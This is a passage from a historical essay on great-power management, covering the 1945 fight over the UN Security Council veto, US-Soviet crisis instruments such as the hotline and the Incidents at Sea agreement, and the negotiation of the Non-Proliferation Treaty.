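Herbert Vere Evatt, Australia's minister for external affairs and a former High Court judge, became the most prominent critic of the Yalta formula. About twenty delegations wanted to narrow the veto, according to Dee's *Dr H.V. Evatt and the Negotiation of the United Nations Charter*, but Evatt prepared more thoroughly than most and briefed reporters constantly. Australia submitted 38 amendments. Evatt told reporters that Australia objected to "a veto on a talking match", but he accepted a veto over the use of force because the great powers would have to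 do the fighting.

The veto came before the committee on the Security Council's procedures on 17 May. New Zealand asked the sponsoring governments exactly which decisions the veto covered. Only the British delegation answered. Sir Alexander Cadogan gave his personal opinion that no veto could stop the Council from investigating a dispute. Evatt disagreed. He thought the text let one great power with no part in a dispute stop the Council from promoting a peaceful settlement, even if the other ten members and both parties wanted one. The Australian cable home, *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), lists fourteen other delegations that spoke for the Australian view, among them Canada, Belgium, Mexico, Brazil and Egypt. Five delegations, including the Soviet republics of Ukraine and Byelorussia, backed the four sponsors. France and South Africa said they would accept the formula for the sake of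 great-power unity. France had by then decided to take its permanent seat, so the critics had lost their most powerful potential leader.

On 22 May the critics on a subcommittee sent the sponsors 23 written questions, which exposed a split among the great powers. On 1 June the Soviet delegation announced that the veto applied even to discussing a dispute, although the American government had publicly said in March that it did not. President Truman's envoy Harry Hopkins was in Moscow for talks about Poland. On 6 June he raised the matter with Stalin, who called it insignificant and accepted the American position.

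The next day the four sponsors issued a joint statement. They agreed that no single member could prevent the Council from discussing a dispute or hearing the parties, but that the veto would apply from the decision to investigate onward. They reasoned that an investigation could begin a "chain of events" that ended in enforcement, and that the Council could not easily stop partway. This overturned Cadogan's reading. The questionnaire had also asked who would decide whether a matter was procedural, and the sponsors answered that this decision would be subject to the veto.

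Senator Tom Connally of the American delegation gave the warning that accompanied the statement. He told the delegates they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they could also say "We tore up the charter!" By his own account, he then ripped up a copy of the draft in front of them.

Evatt pressed for a vote on an amendment to remove the veto from peaceful settlement, although he knew he could not win a two-thirds majority. In Canberra the acting prime minister, Chifley (1945), in *Chifley to Forde and Evatt*, worried that a deadlock would cancel the gains Australia had made and deepen anxiety at home over recent signs of strain between Britain, the United States and Russia. Evatt (1945), in *Evatt to Chifley*, reported on 13 June that the amendment had failed by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions and 5 delegations absent. Its supporters included New Zealand, the Netherlands,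 Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Cuba. Belgium, Canada and India abstained, although they had declared support for Australia's general position. Even if every abstaining and absent delegation had voted for the amendment, the result would have been 30 votes to 20, short of two-thirds.

The committee then approved the Yalta formula by 30 votes to 2, with Colombia and Cuba opposed and 15 delegations abstaining. If at least 14 of those 15 had voted no, the formula would have fallen short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Although the smaller states could not write their own rule into the Charter, together they could have blocked the great powers' rule and chose not to.

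### Legalised hegemony

In *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), the international lawyer Gerry Simpson calls arrangements of this kind legalised hegemony, in which an elite of powerful states treat one another as rough equals. Lesser states recognise the elite's superior status as a political fact, and this gives the elite constitutional privileges, rights and duties. Bull uses "hegemony" for a great power's control over its neighbours, whereas Simpson's legalised hegemony rests on law and on lesser states' acceptance.

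Simpson traces legalised hegemony to the Vienna settlement, and treats the 1907 conference as a break in its history and the UN Charter as its return. The Charter's first principle is the sovereign equality of all members. The conference committee that drafted the clause explained that states are equal before the law and entitled to the rights of full sovereignty, but did not say that they have equal votes in every body. The veto was therefore compatible with sovereign equality under the Charter's text, though smaller states still saw it as a breach of that principle.

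Consent separates legalised hegemony from simple domination, and that consent can be more or less free. In *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux*, Simpson (2013) returned to legalised hegemony with the 2003 invasion of Iraq in mind, asking how to restrain hegemony when it threatens the rule of law and when it might be worth promoting for a greater political end.

### Three complaints and their replies

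Smaller states' protests from 1815 to 1945 combined three complaints that are easy to confuse. A state could object that it had never agreed to an arrangement, that the arrangement did not bind the great powers, or that it placed burdens on people who were not present when it was made. Answering one complaint may not answer the others.

Labrador and Wintzingerode complained mainly about consent. The delegates at San Francisco had the same grievance, because three leaders had settled the voting formula at Yalta before the conference met. The sponsors replied that their formula took less from smaller states than it seemed to. Permanent members had always had a veto in the League Council, and under the new rules they would need the votes of at least two elected members to act, so any five elected members could together block them. This was true, but each small state on the Council lost the individual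 veto it had held in the League. The 15 abstentions are better evidence of consent, since delegations that could have defeated the formula let it pass. When the General Assembly debated the veto in 1946, several Spanish American delegates resented the suggestion that they had abstained under pressure. Their governments had probably chosen, reluctantly, to accept a flawed Charter rather than have none.

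Evatt complained mainly that a permanent member could veto enforcement against itself or a friend, so the Council could discipline every state except those best able to start a large war. Defenders of the veto replied that a body without the great powers would fail as the League had, and that any attempt to coerce one of them would bring on the war the body existed to prevent. Truman later wrote that "without such a veto no arrangement would have passed the Senate". These were strong arguments for a veto over the use of force, and Evatt had conceded that veto from the beginning.

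The League's history was a weaker defence of the veto over investigation and mediation. It showed that the great powers had to be members, but not that each of them needed the right to stop an inquiry. The sponsors filled this gap with the chain-of-events argument, which assumes that investigating a quarrel partly commits the Council to fight over it. But the Council could investigate, find little danger and stop. The great powers' warnings also proved less firm than they sounded. On 1 June the Soviet Union insisted on a veto over discussion, and it gave up this demand within a week. Nobody knows whether it would have given way on mediation as well, because the other sponsors did not want to ask.

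The third complaint came from people who had no seat, or from others on their behalf. Poland had no delegation at San Francisco because the sponsors could not agree on who should represent it. In Moscow, Hopkins and Stalin discussed its government without it. The Yalta terms on trusteeship, the international supervision of dependent territories, covered former League mandates, territory taken from the enemy and any colonies a state chose to submit. Britain and France did not have to place their colonies under it. Every UN member would have to carry out the Security Council's decisions, whether or not it sat on the Council.

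The great powers answered that those who carried the burden should have the decisive voice. Connally argued that the United States would supply most of the resources and manpower. In return, the conference accepted a Canadian amendment that gave members outside the Council the right to take part in decisions about using their own troops. A Dutch delegate summed up the principle as "no military action without representation". This was a fair answer to the states at the conference, but the only reply to Poles and people under colonial rule was that a stable order would benefit them too, much as the five powers had told the Belgians in the 1830s.

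### What the smaller states won and lost

On 23 June, Evatt (1945) announced in *Evatt to Makin* that the conference had adopted, accepted in principle or made unnecessary 26 of Australia's 38 amendments, although none of the 26 narrowed the veto. The figure is generous because it includes changes that others had also sought.

Smaller states made their most valuable gains on the powers of the General Assembly. The great powers had wanted to confine it largely to general principles. Evatt negotiated directly with the heads of the American and Soviet delegations, and the final text lets the Assembly discuss anything within the scope of the Charter and make recommendations on it, unless the Security Council is already dealing with the matter. This gave smaller states a forum that no great power could close. Its recommendations were not binding, but in 1950, when Soviet vetoes had blocked the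 Council, the United States turned to the Assembly to recommend collective action. Dee thinks Evatt succeeded here because he sensed that he could win, and that he knew when to back away on the veto.

The states that resisted in 1907 had a stronger bargaining position than smaller states did in 1945. No state needed the new court, so the smaller states lost little by refusing it. In 1945 many of them had just been invaded or feared another war, and a failed conference would have hurt them more than it would have hurt the United States or the Soviet Union. They could bargain over the new body's procedures, but they could not credibly threaten to reject it.

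The smaller states' most lasting loss was over amendments. Evatt saw great-power leadership as a temporary arrangement for the postwar years, and proposed that the Charter could be amended with the agreement of three of the five permanent members. The conference instead required all five to ratify any change, so each could protect its own privilege indefinitely. In 1965 the members added four elected seats to the Council, bringing it to fifteen, and left the veto unchanged.

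Cuba tried to reopen the question of the veto as early as 1946. It proposed a conference to revise the Charter, and then only a committee to study revision. The United States voted against both proposals. In the Assembly that December, the delegate of the Philippines, then the world's youngest republic, said the American position baffled his delegation, since Connally had declared in the disarmament debate that the United States would not tolerate a veto there (United Nations, 1946).

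## Crisis management between the United States and the Soviet Union, 1962 to 1991

From 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union could each veto Security Council action, so the Council could not restrain them and they had to handle their confrontations directly. For seventeen years they did so through ambassadors, public notes and occasional summits. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, they began to add agreed procedures for crisis management, the steps by which rivals keep a confrontation from becoming a war. The superpowers worked at crisis management more deliberately than at any other function Bull assigned to great powers.

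### Slow letters in October 1962

American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962, and eight days later President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggested a way out in a letter. A messenger brought it to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington), according to the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). The embassy's translation is marked 7 p.m. History.com's *In Case of Emergency* reports that processing the letter of about 3,000 words took more than 12 hours.

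On October 26, 1962, Khrushchev hinted that he would withdraw Soviet weapons from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade the island. The next morning Radio Moscow broadcast another letter, in which he also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers could only guess why the terms had changed. They decided to answer the earlier letter, while the president's brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would also be removed. The White House sent Kennedy's *Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962) at 8:05 p.m. on October 27 and also gave the text to the press. Khrushchev accepted over the radio on October 28. Kennedy's telegram of October 28 (1962) answered the broadcast because the official text had not yet arrived.

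Communication from the Soviet embassy in Washington was also slow. The ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that Western Union sent a messenger on a bicycle to collect his coded telegrams.

Some of the worst moments arose outside the leaders' correspondence. On 27 October a Soviet air-defence unit shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and another U-2 strayed over Siberia. The US Navy was also dropping small practice charges to make Soviet submarines surface. Washington had told Moscow what the signal meant, but the submarine commanders later said they never received the message. A direct line between the two leaders could not have solved that problem, and several later agreements dealt with lower levels of command.

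### The hotline

In 1958 the American strategist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin proposed a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders, but the two governments did not agree on one at the time. The United States formally proposed a link at a disarmament conference in Geneva in December 1962. The Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June, and the link began operating on 30 August. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, calls the memorandum the two countries' first bilateral arms control agreement.

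The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, set up a link between the two governments for use "in time of emergency". It made each government responsible for running its own end and for delivering messages promptly to its leader. Washington wanted to keep the link free of ordinary business and had in mind a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation.

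The hotline between Washington and Moscow was a teletype, a machine that sends typed text over a wire, rather than the red telephone of popular imagination. Its designers feared that leaders on a telephone might lose their tempers or misunderstand an interpreter. A cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit as a backup. Military staff worked the American terminal in the Pentagon, and operators tested the line every hour. According to Crypto Museum, the cable was accidentally cut several times, once by a Finnish farmer with a bulldozer. In 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits, and in 1984 they agreed to add a fax link that could carry maps.

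### Accidents, ships and missile launches

The hotline let leaders exchange messages quickly, but the two governments first agreed on which events to report in the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War of 30 September 1971, usually called the accidents agreement. Each side promised to maintain safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. Each would notify the other at once of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war, and would try to disable or destroy its own weapon if one was involved. Each would also report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, or interference with those systems, if they could create such a risk. Both sides agreed to give advance notice of missile tests that would fly beyond their own territory towards the other country. They were to use the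 hotline for urgent notices and other channels for the rest.

Naval officers negotiated the next agreement, on incidents at sea. In the 1960s the Soviet Union built an ocean-going fleet, and Soviet and American ships and aircraft regularly shadowed and harassed each other. In 1967 Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS *Walker* in the Sea of Japan. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after several low passes near the carrier USS *Essex*, killing its whole crew. The United States proposed talks that year, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, an encyclopedia entry, credits naval staff on both sides with finishing the negotiations in two sessions of nine days each. US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

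*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) sets out the rules of the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Ships had to stay clear of one another, keep out of each other's formations and use recognised signals. They could not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots had to take care when approaching ships and aircraft, and could not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side had to issue warnings before doing anything dangerous on the high seas. The Soviet negotiators had wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans preferred to leave distance to commanders' judgement. The Americans also insisted that the rules not cover encounters between submarines.

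The two navies sent each other complaints through the naval attachés at their embassies and met every year to review the incidents. Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American side at the first review in 1973, told his delegation to stay away from intelligence matters and to accept that the Russians might be right. In *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), the naval historian David Winkler recounts that when the Soviet admiral asked about luggage an airline had lost, Weinel joked that the Americans had not finished searching it. The admiral spent the rest of the visit praising Weinel's honesty. The meeting also produced a protocol that banned simulated attacks on merchant ships.

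President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles at their 1972 summit in Moscow. They promised to avoid military confrontations and declared that seeking unilateral advantage at the other's expense was inconsistent with their aims. On 22 June 1973 they added the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which committed each side not to use or threaten force against the other, its allies or third countries in circumstances that could endanger international peace. If relations anywhere appeared to involve a risk of nuclear conflict, the two would "immediately enter into urgent consultations". The agreement had no office, reporting form or list of qualifying events, and the leaders themselves had to judge when it applied.

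The 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War began as a Soviet proposal that the two countries renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. This alarmed NATO, which relied on American nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet attack in Europe. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, spent about a year weakening it with secret help from a British diplomat, Sir Thomas Brimelow. Even so, French officials saw the result as a step towards joint rule by the superpowers.

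In the 1980s, US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres where American and Soviet officers could work on crises together. The foreign ministers signed a more modest agreement on 15 September 1987, under which each country would run its own Nuclear Risk Reduction Centre, the American one in the State Department and the Soviet one in the Defence Ministry, with a direct satellite link between them. Duty officers used the link to send standard notices, at first mostly about missile launches and later the many inspection notices that new arms treaties required, while leaders kept the hotline for crises.

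In 1988 the two governments agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of every test of a long-range ballistic missile, whatever its direction, with the planned date, launch area and impact area. A 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities set procedures for dealing with troops or aircraft that strayed across a border and with hazardous use of lasers. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Mitigating Miscalculation* that the modest, clearly defined agreements on launch notice have been durable and successful.

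### Twenty messages in June 1967

The fullest public record of hotline use comes from the June 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. In *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, Simon and Simon (2017) examined all 20 messages and called the exchange the first of 11 known episodes of Cold War use. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, opened the exchange on 5 June, the day the war began. Neither side had used the line in the three weeks when the crisis was building.

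The hotline's clearest success came on 8 June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship in the Mediterranean. American carrier aircraft flew towards the ship, and Soviet commanders might have taken them for an intervention on Israel's side. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to explain the flights to Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin, who had not yet heard about the attack from anyone else. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

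On 10 June 1967, as Israeli troops advanced in Syria, a Soviet ally, Kosygin warned Johnson over the hotline that the Soviet Union would take necessary actions, "including military", unless Israel stopped. Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast but made no threat over the hotline, and the two leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours. The fighting stopped that day, partly because Israel had already taken what it wanted. Simon and Simon credit the calm American response more than the hotline, but Johnson would have found it harder to reassure Kosygin in time without a fast channel.

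The hotline was also faster than the governments using it. On the night of 5 to 6 June the Soviet leadership approved a message to Johnson but did not send it for about ten hours. On 10 June a Soviet intelligence officer arranged a lunch with an American official to find out how Washington would react to Soviet intervention, but the lunch took place after the leaders had finished their exchange. Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiating. Miller points out that a message can inflame a crisis as easily as calm it. Kissinger used the hotline to press Moscow during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan.

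### Counting naval incidents

The most cited figure for the naval agreement is a fall in incidents from about 100 a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo takes it from an article by a retired American admiral, Eric McVadon. Incidents probably did fall, but the count depends on what the navies chose to record. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a notice of Winkler's later book on the subject, says that he lists over 300 reportable incidents since 1972, including Chinese ones. At 40 a year, the American and Soviet navies alone would have passed that total by 1980. The two figures must rest on different definitions, and neither accounts for how often the fleets met.

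The war of October 1973 is a better test because the fleets were in very heavy contact. The Soviet Union and the United States sent nearly 150 warships to the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides, and Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them. The rules did not make the fleets less able to destroy each other, and many ships stayed within missile range of their opponents, but no captain started a fight by accident.

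American officers also described complaints that changed behaviour. John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1983 that when a pattern of Soviet harassment appeared, the Americans raised it at the annual meeting and it stopped. He also said the Americans had changed how they flew alongside Soviet bombers after the Soviets objected. That September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships interfered with American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreck. The US Navy protested under the agreement, and the interference ended. Most of this testimony is American. McKinney (2019) notes in a review that Winkler's *Incidents at Sea* uses almost no Russian sources, so we know much less about what Soviet officers thought of the rules.

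### The alert of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, about fifteen weeks after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War. Soviet leaders had learned a few days earlier that war was coming and had begun to fly Soviet families out of both countries, but they did not consult Washington. In the second week of the war, both superpowers were flying weapons to their allies.

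The Security Council adopted the superpowers' joint call for a ceasefire on 22 October, but Israeli forces then surrounded an Egyptian army east of the Suez Canal. Brezhnev complained to Nixon over the hotline on the 23rd. His most alarming message came the following night, in a letter that Dobrynin read to Kissinger over an ordinary telephone. Brezhnev proposed that American and Soviet troops enforce the ceasefire together, and said that otherwise he would have to consider acting alone.

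Kissinger and a small group of officials met in the White House while Nixon was upstairs. Shortly before midnight they raised the alert level of American forces worldwide, including nuclear forces, to DEFCON 3. They did not tell Moscow, expecting Soviet intelligence to notice, and most NATO allies learned of the alert hours later. In a written answer that reached Dobrynin before dawn, they warned that unilateral Soviet action would violate the June agreement. Egypt then dropped its request for superpower troops, the Soviet leadership decided not to respond to the alert, and the UN sent a force without troops from the permanent members of the Security Council.

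Each government could accuse the other of breaking the agreement. The Soviet Union had not warned of an attack it expected, and it had threatened to intervene. The United States had responded with a nuclear alert to a proposal for joint action. Kissinger later defended the agreement as a standard that Washington could hold Moscow to, and his letter used it that way. However, the agreement called for consultation at the first sign of nuclear danger, and the United States issued the alert before consulting.

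### Two scares in 1983

The accidents agreement had a clearer trigger, but it depended on governments being willing to report their own failures. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system indicated one American missile launch and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, judged that a real attack would involve more than five missiles and that the new system had probably failed. He reported a false alarm to his superiors before ground radar could confirm it. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflected off high clouds.

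Moscow did not notify Washington, and the outside world heard about the incident only in the 1990s. The agreement covered warnings of unidentified objects when these could create a risk of nuclear war, so there was a good case for notifying Washington. But reporting such a failure reveals a weakness in the warning system to the enemy. The United States had not notified Moscow either in November 1979, when a training tape at its air defence headquarters produced false signs of a massive Soviet attack. Brezhnev learned of the error from press reports and protested to President Jimmy Carter.

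Six weeks after Petrov's false alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the move from conventional to nuclear war. They used new codes and periods of radio silence, but moved few troops. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the senior US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe, saw signs of the change and advised against raising the American alert level in response.

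A 1990 American intelligence review, declassified in 2015, concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations on "a hair trigger". But the historian Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders did not believe an attack was imminent. Even if he is right, the formal instruments contributed little. The notification rules covered missiles and large troop movements, not a headquarters exercise, and nobody used the hotline. Petrov and Perroots each made a sensible decision without knowing whether the other side would do the same.

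### Sharing the locks on nuclear weapons

The superpowers could also make each other's weapons safer. Around 1960 American engineers developed permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because allied forces held some of those weapons. A Soviet weapon without such a lock also endangered Americans, so officials considered whether to tell the Soviets about the device.

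In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, outlined the coded locks on American nuclear weapons in a public speech that he expected Soviet officials to read. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied this case and later ones in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). Ding argues that the most important factor in sharing safety technology is how much a government has to reveal. The idea of a coded lock is simple enough to pass on without details of the warhead, and a competent weapons laboratory can work out the rest. More complex safety systems depend on practical knowledge that engineers have to explain in person, which requires trust between laboratories. American and Russian weapons scientists built such contacts only as the Cold War ended, and the United States cut off similar exchanges with China in the late 1990s after accusations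 of spying.

There is better evidence for the theory than for the claim that the American hint changed Soviet practice. Soviet leaders already kept tight political control over warheads and had their own reasons to fear a rogue officer, so we cannot say how much the hint influenced them. One argument against sharing is that a government with safer weapons may feel able to move them closer to the front or keep them on higher alert. That danger is smaller for a lock than for most military technology, because a lock does not make the weapon more destructive or accurate.

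### George, Lebow and Bull on the record

The American political scientist Alexander George led the most thorough study of these arrangements, *Managing U.S.-Soviet Rivalry* (1983). He found that narrow rules for a particular place or activity lasted longer than broad codes of conduct. In his account, the Basic Principles failed because Soviet leaders read them as American recognition that the two countries were equals, while American leaders read them as a Soviet promise of restraint in the Third World. Within a few years the two countries were backing opposite sides in Angola, and each accused the other of bad faith.

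The understanding that ended the missile crisis lasted much better. The Soviet Union would keep offensive weapons out of Cuba, and the United States would not invade. In 1970, after American flights revealed signs of a Soviet submarine base at Cienfuegos, Kissinger and Dobrynin avoided a public confrontation by extending the understanding to cover such bases. A 1971 agreement on Berlin likewise set rules for travel between West Germany and West Berlin.

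George's finding that narrow agreements last does not depend on easy cases. The naval rules did not require either side to give up any ships, but other agreements covered Berlin, where American and Soviet tanks had faced each other in 1961, and Cuba, which had nearly led to nuclear war. Rules written for known trouble spots do not cover new ones, however, and the Middle East had no comparable rules in 1973.

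In *Nuclear Crisis Management: A Dangerous Illusion* (1987), Richard Ned Lebow argues that the whole idea of managing a nuclear crisis is unsafe. He thinks American officials drew too flattering a lesson from the Cuban missile crisis, which they remembered as a success of cool judgement by leaders. He describes three ways a crisis could end in war. A government might strike first because it expects an attack, lose control of its own forces, or escalate in the mistaken belief that the other side will back down. Measures against one danger can increase another. For example, giving local commanders authority to fire allows retaliation if an attack kills the leadership, but makes an unauthorised launch more likely. Lebow therefore puts more weight on making command systems less vulnerable and lowering alert levels than on advice to leaders.

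The events of 27 October 1962 and the two scares of 1983 support Lebow, because in each case much depended on officers whom the leaders were not directing at the time. The naval agreement is the best reply to his criticism, since it changed how such officers behaved, but it did so through rules and repeated meetings in peacetime rather than through skilful decisions during a crisis. His criticism therefore applies more to reliance on the hotline than to the more routine agreements.

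In his 1980 essay "The Great Irresponsibles?", Bull allowed that the superpowers had some claim to be called managers in the 1960s and early 1970s, because they had avoided war with each other and negotiated limits on nuclear arms. He thought they had since forfeited it. Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter had asked the Senate to put off a vote on the second treaty limiting strategic arms, and both countries were rearming. Bull also doubted that either was suited to the role, because each was large and self-sufficient enough to ignore outside opinion and took its own social system as a model for the world.

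The surviving agreements do not refute Bull, because they mostly protected the superpowers from each other. Rules for the conduct of warships did little for the people of Angola and Afghanistan. Other governments had objected to the 1973 agreement much as they had to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They had less reason to object to the technical instruments, which put no burden on them, and several governments made similar arrangements. France set up its own hotline to Moscow in 1966 and Britain did so in 1967. Britain also signed a naval agreement with the Soviet Union in 1986.

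### What made the instruments usable

The agreements that officers and officials regularly used covered events that both sides could recognise. A missile test has a launch site, a date and a visible plume, and two captains know when their ships have nearly collided. The 1973 agreement referred to a "dangerous exacerbation" of relations, which the two governments could not identify in the same way because each blamed the other for it.

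It was also clear which government was responsible for each incident. A destroyer could be identified by its flag and number, and its captain answered to a navy that could order him to stop. The rules were weaker where responsibility or jurisdiction was less clear. The naval agreement applied only on the high seas, and in February 1988 Soviet warships rammed two American ships in waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its own. The governments settled the dispute in September 1989 at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, by agreeing on a common interpretation of the right of passage.

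Pedrozo similarly argues that a US-Chinese version of the agreement, as a deal between navies, would not bind the fisheries and ocean-agency vessels responsible for most of the harassment of American ships off China between 2005 and 2009, or the civilian boats responsible for some of it. A channel for AI incidents would have the same problem if the system involved belonged to a private company, or if nobody could say whose it was.

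The regular meetings held under the Incidents at Sea Agreement mattered as much as its rules. In April 1980, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly harassing the USS *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review of the agreement. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon lawyer, argued that a postponement could let the Soviets claim a breach, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress. The American delegation went to Moscow in May but declined the usual sightseeing. Its Soviet hosts were rather hurt and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

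## Joint management of nuclear spread and climate change, 1968 to 2022

Washington and Moscow wrote their crisis agreements to protect themselves from each other. But other governments could also cause nuclear weapons to spread, and the superpowers could reduce that danger only by limiting what those governments did. Climate change is similar because every country emits greenhouse gases, although a few emit most of them. In both fields the strongest states agreed on terms among themselves and then asked the rest to accept them, with very different results.

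The superpowers had helped create the nuclear problem. According to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), they gave up secrecy in the 1950s and began sharing nuclear technology with allies such as France and China. They then worked together to found the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957 to place safeguards (accounting rules and inspections) on nuclear assistance. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, becoming the fourth and fifth states to do so.

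### One draft from two rivals

Ireland asked the United Nations in 1959 to support a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and after the Cuban missile crisis Kennedy and Khrushchev both took up the idea. William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in 1964 that if smaller countries had nuclear weapons, their local wars would be more likely to draw in the great powers. Both superpowers also wanted to keep their military lead and their influence over allies.

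West Germany was the main obstacle to agreement. In 1960 the United States had proposed a multilateral force of missile-carrying submarines that would belong to NATO, partly to dissuade the West Germans from building their own bomb. Moscow believed the force could give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. Selezneva (2025), in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, points out that Washington had to negotiate with both Moscow and its own allies, while the Soviet leadership was much freer to set its own position. The talks began to progress only in 1965, when the Americans let the multilateral force lapse.

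The two governments then found wording that left room for NATO's existing arrangements. Under Article I, a nuclear-armed state may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", which rules out giving them to an alliance as well as to a country. The United States could still keep bombs on allied territory under American control and discuss their use with its allies. Foster assured the West German ambassador in January 1967 that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit, though he did not want to emphasize this to the Soviets. Soviet criticism of these arrangements was muted during the Cold War, but since 2014 Russia has argued that they violate the treaty.

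By the end of June 1967 the American and Soviet foreign ministers had finished the text of the non-proliferation treaty except for a clause on verification, according to *Nuclear Treaty* (1967), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*. On 24 August the two governments, which jointly chaired an eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva, submitted identical drafts with the inspection article left blank. The committee could endorse a treaty only if every member agreed. According to a State Department telegram from the mission in Geneva, the Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, saw no problem in finding a way for the two chairmen to report their draft to the General Assembly without that endorsement.

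The superpowers did not agree on the inspection article until January 1968. The members of Euratom, the nuclear agency of the European Community, wanted to go on inspecting themselves, and Moscow suspected that these NATO countries would be lenient with one another. The Americans proposed letting non-nuclear states make their agreements with the IAEA singly or as a group. In a declassified conversation from December 1967, included in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), the Soviet diplomat Yuli Vorontsov called for speed because the non-nuclear countries were ganging up on both superpowers and only a month or two remained to agree. Moscow accepted the American text a few weeks later. Pressure from weaker states had helped the two rivals reach agreement.

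### What each side promised

Non-nuclear states that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. In return they may develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, with help from countries that already have it. Under Article VI all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so only five countries can qualify, and those five do not have to accept inspection.

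The superpowers' draft treaty of August 1967 had no article on disarmament. Mexico proposed one that September because non-nuclear states feared "being frozen indefinitely into second class status", in the words of the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (2018). The superpowers accepted the article only as a duty to negotiate, without a deadline or numerical target. Italy and West Germany objected to a treaty of unlimited duration, and the United States settled for a 25-year term.

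American officials planned the General Assembly debate to isolate countries that were close to a bomb, such as India, from the large majority that had no prospect of building one. On 12 June 1968 the Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, including France, India, Brazil and Argentina. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July and came into force in March 1970.

Countries did not all face the same choice. Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, pictures nuclear spread as a large number of Prisoner's Dilemmas between local rivals, to which the superpowers responded with a mix of threats and bribes. In simplified notation, which is not Verdier's own, a government gives up the bomb when

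B + S + pF ≥ V

where V is what the bomb is worth to it, B is the security it gains because its rival also abstains, S is any bribe, such as an alliance guarantee or a reactor, p is the chance that others will catch it if it cheats, and F is the penalty.

Suppose that V is 10, B is 6, S is 2 and F is 8. The government will then comply if the chance of detection is at least one in four. If the rival stays outside the treaty, B falls to zero, and the government will comply only if detection is certain. Pakistan was in roughly this position. In April 1968 the American ambassador there learned from Japanese diplomats that Pakistan would definitely not sign unless India did. Argentina and Chile held back because Brazil did.

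### Inspectors and suppliers

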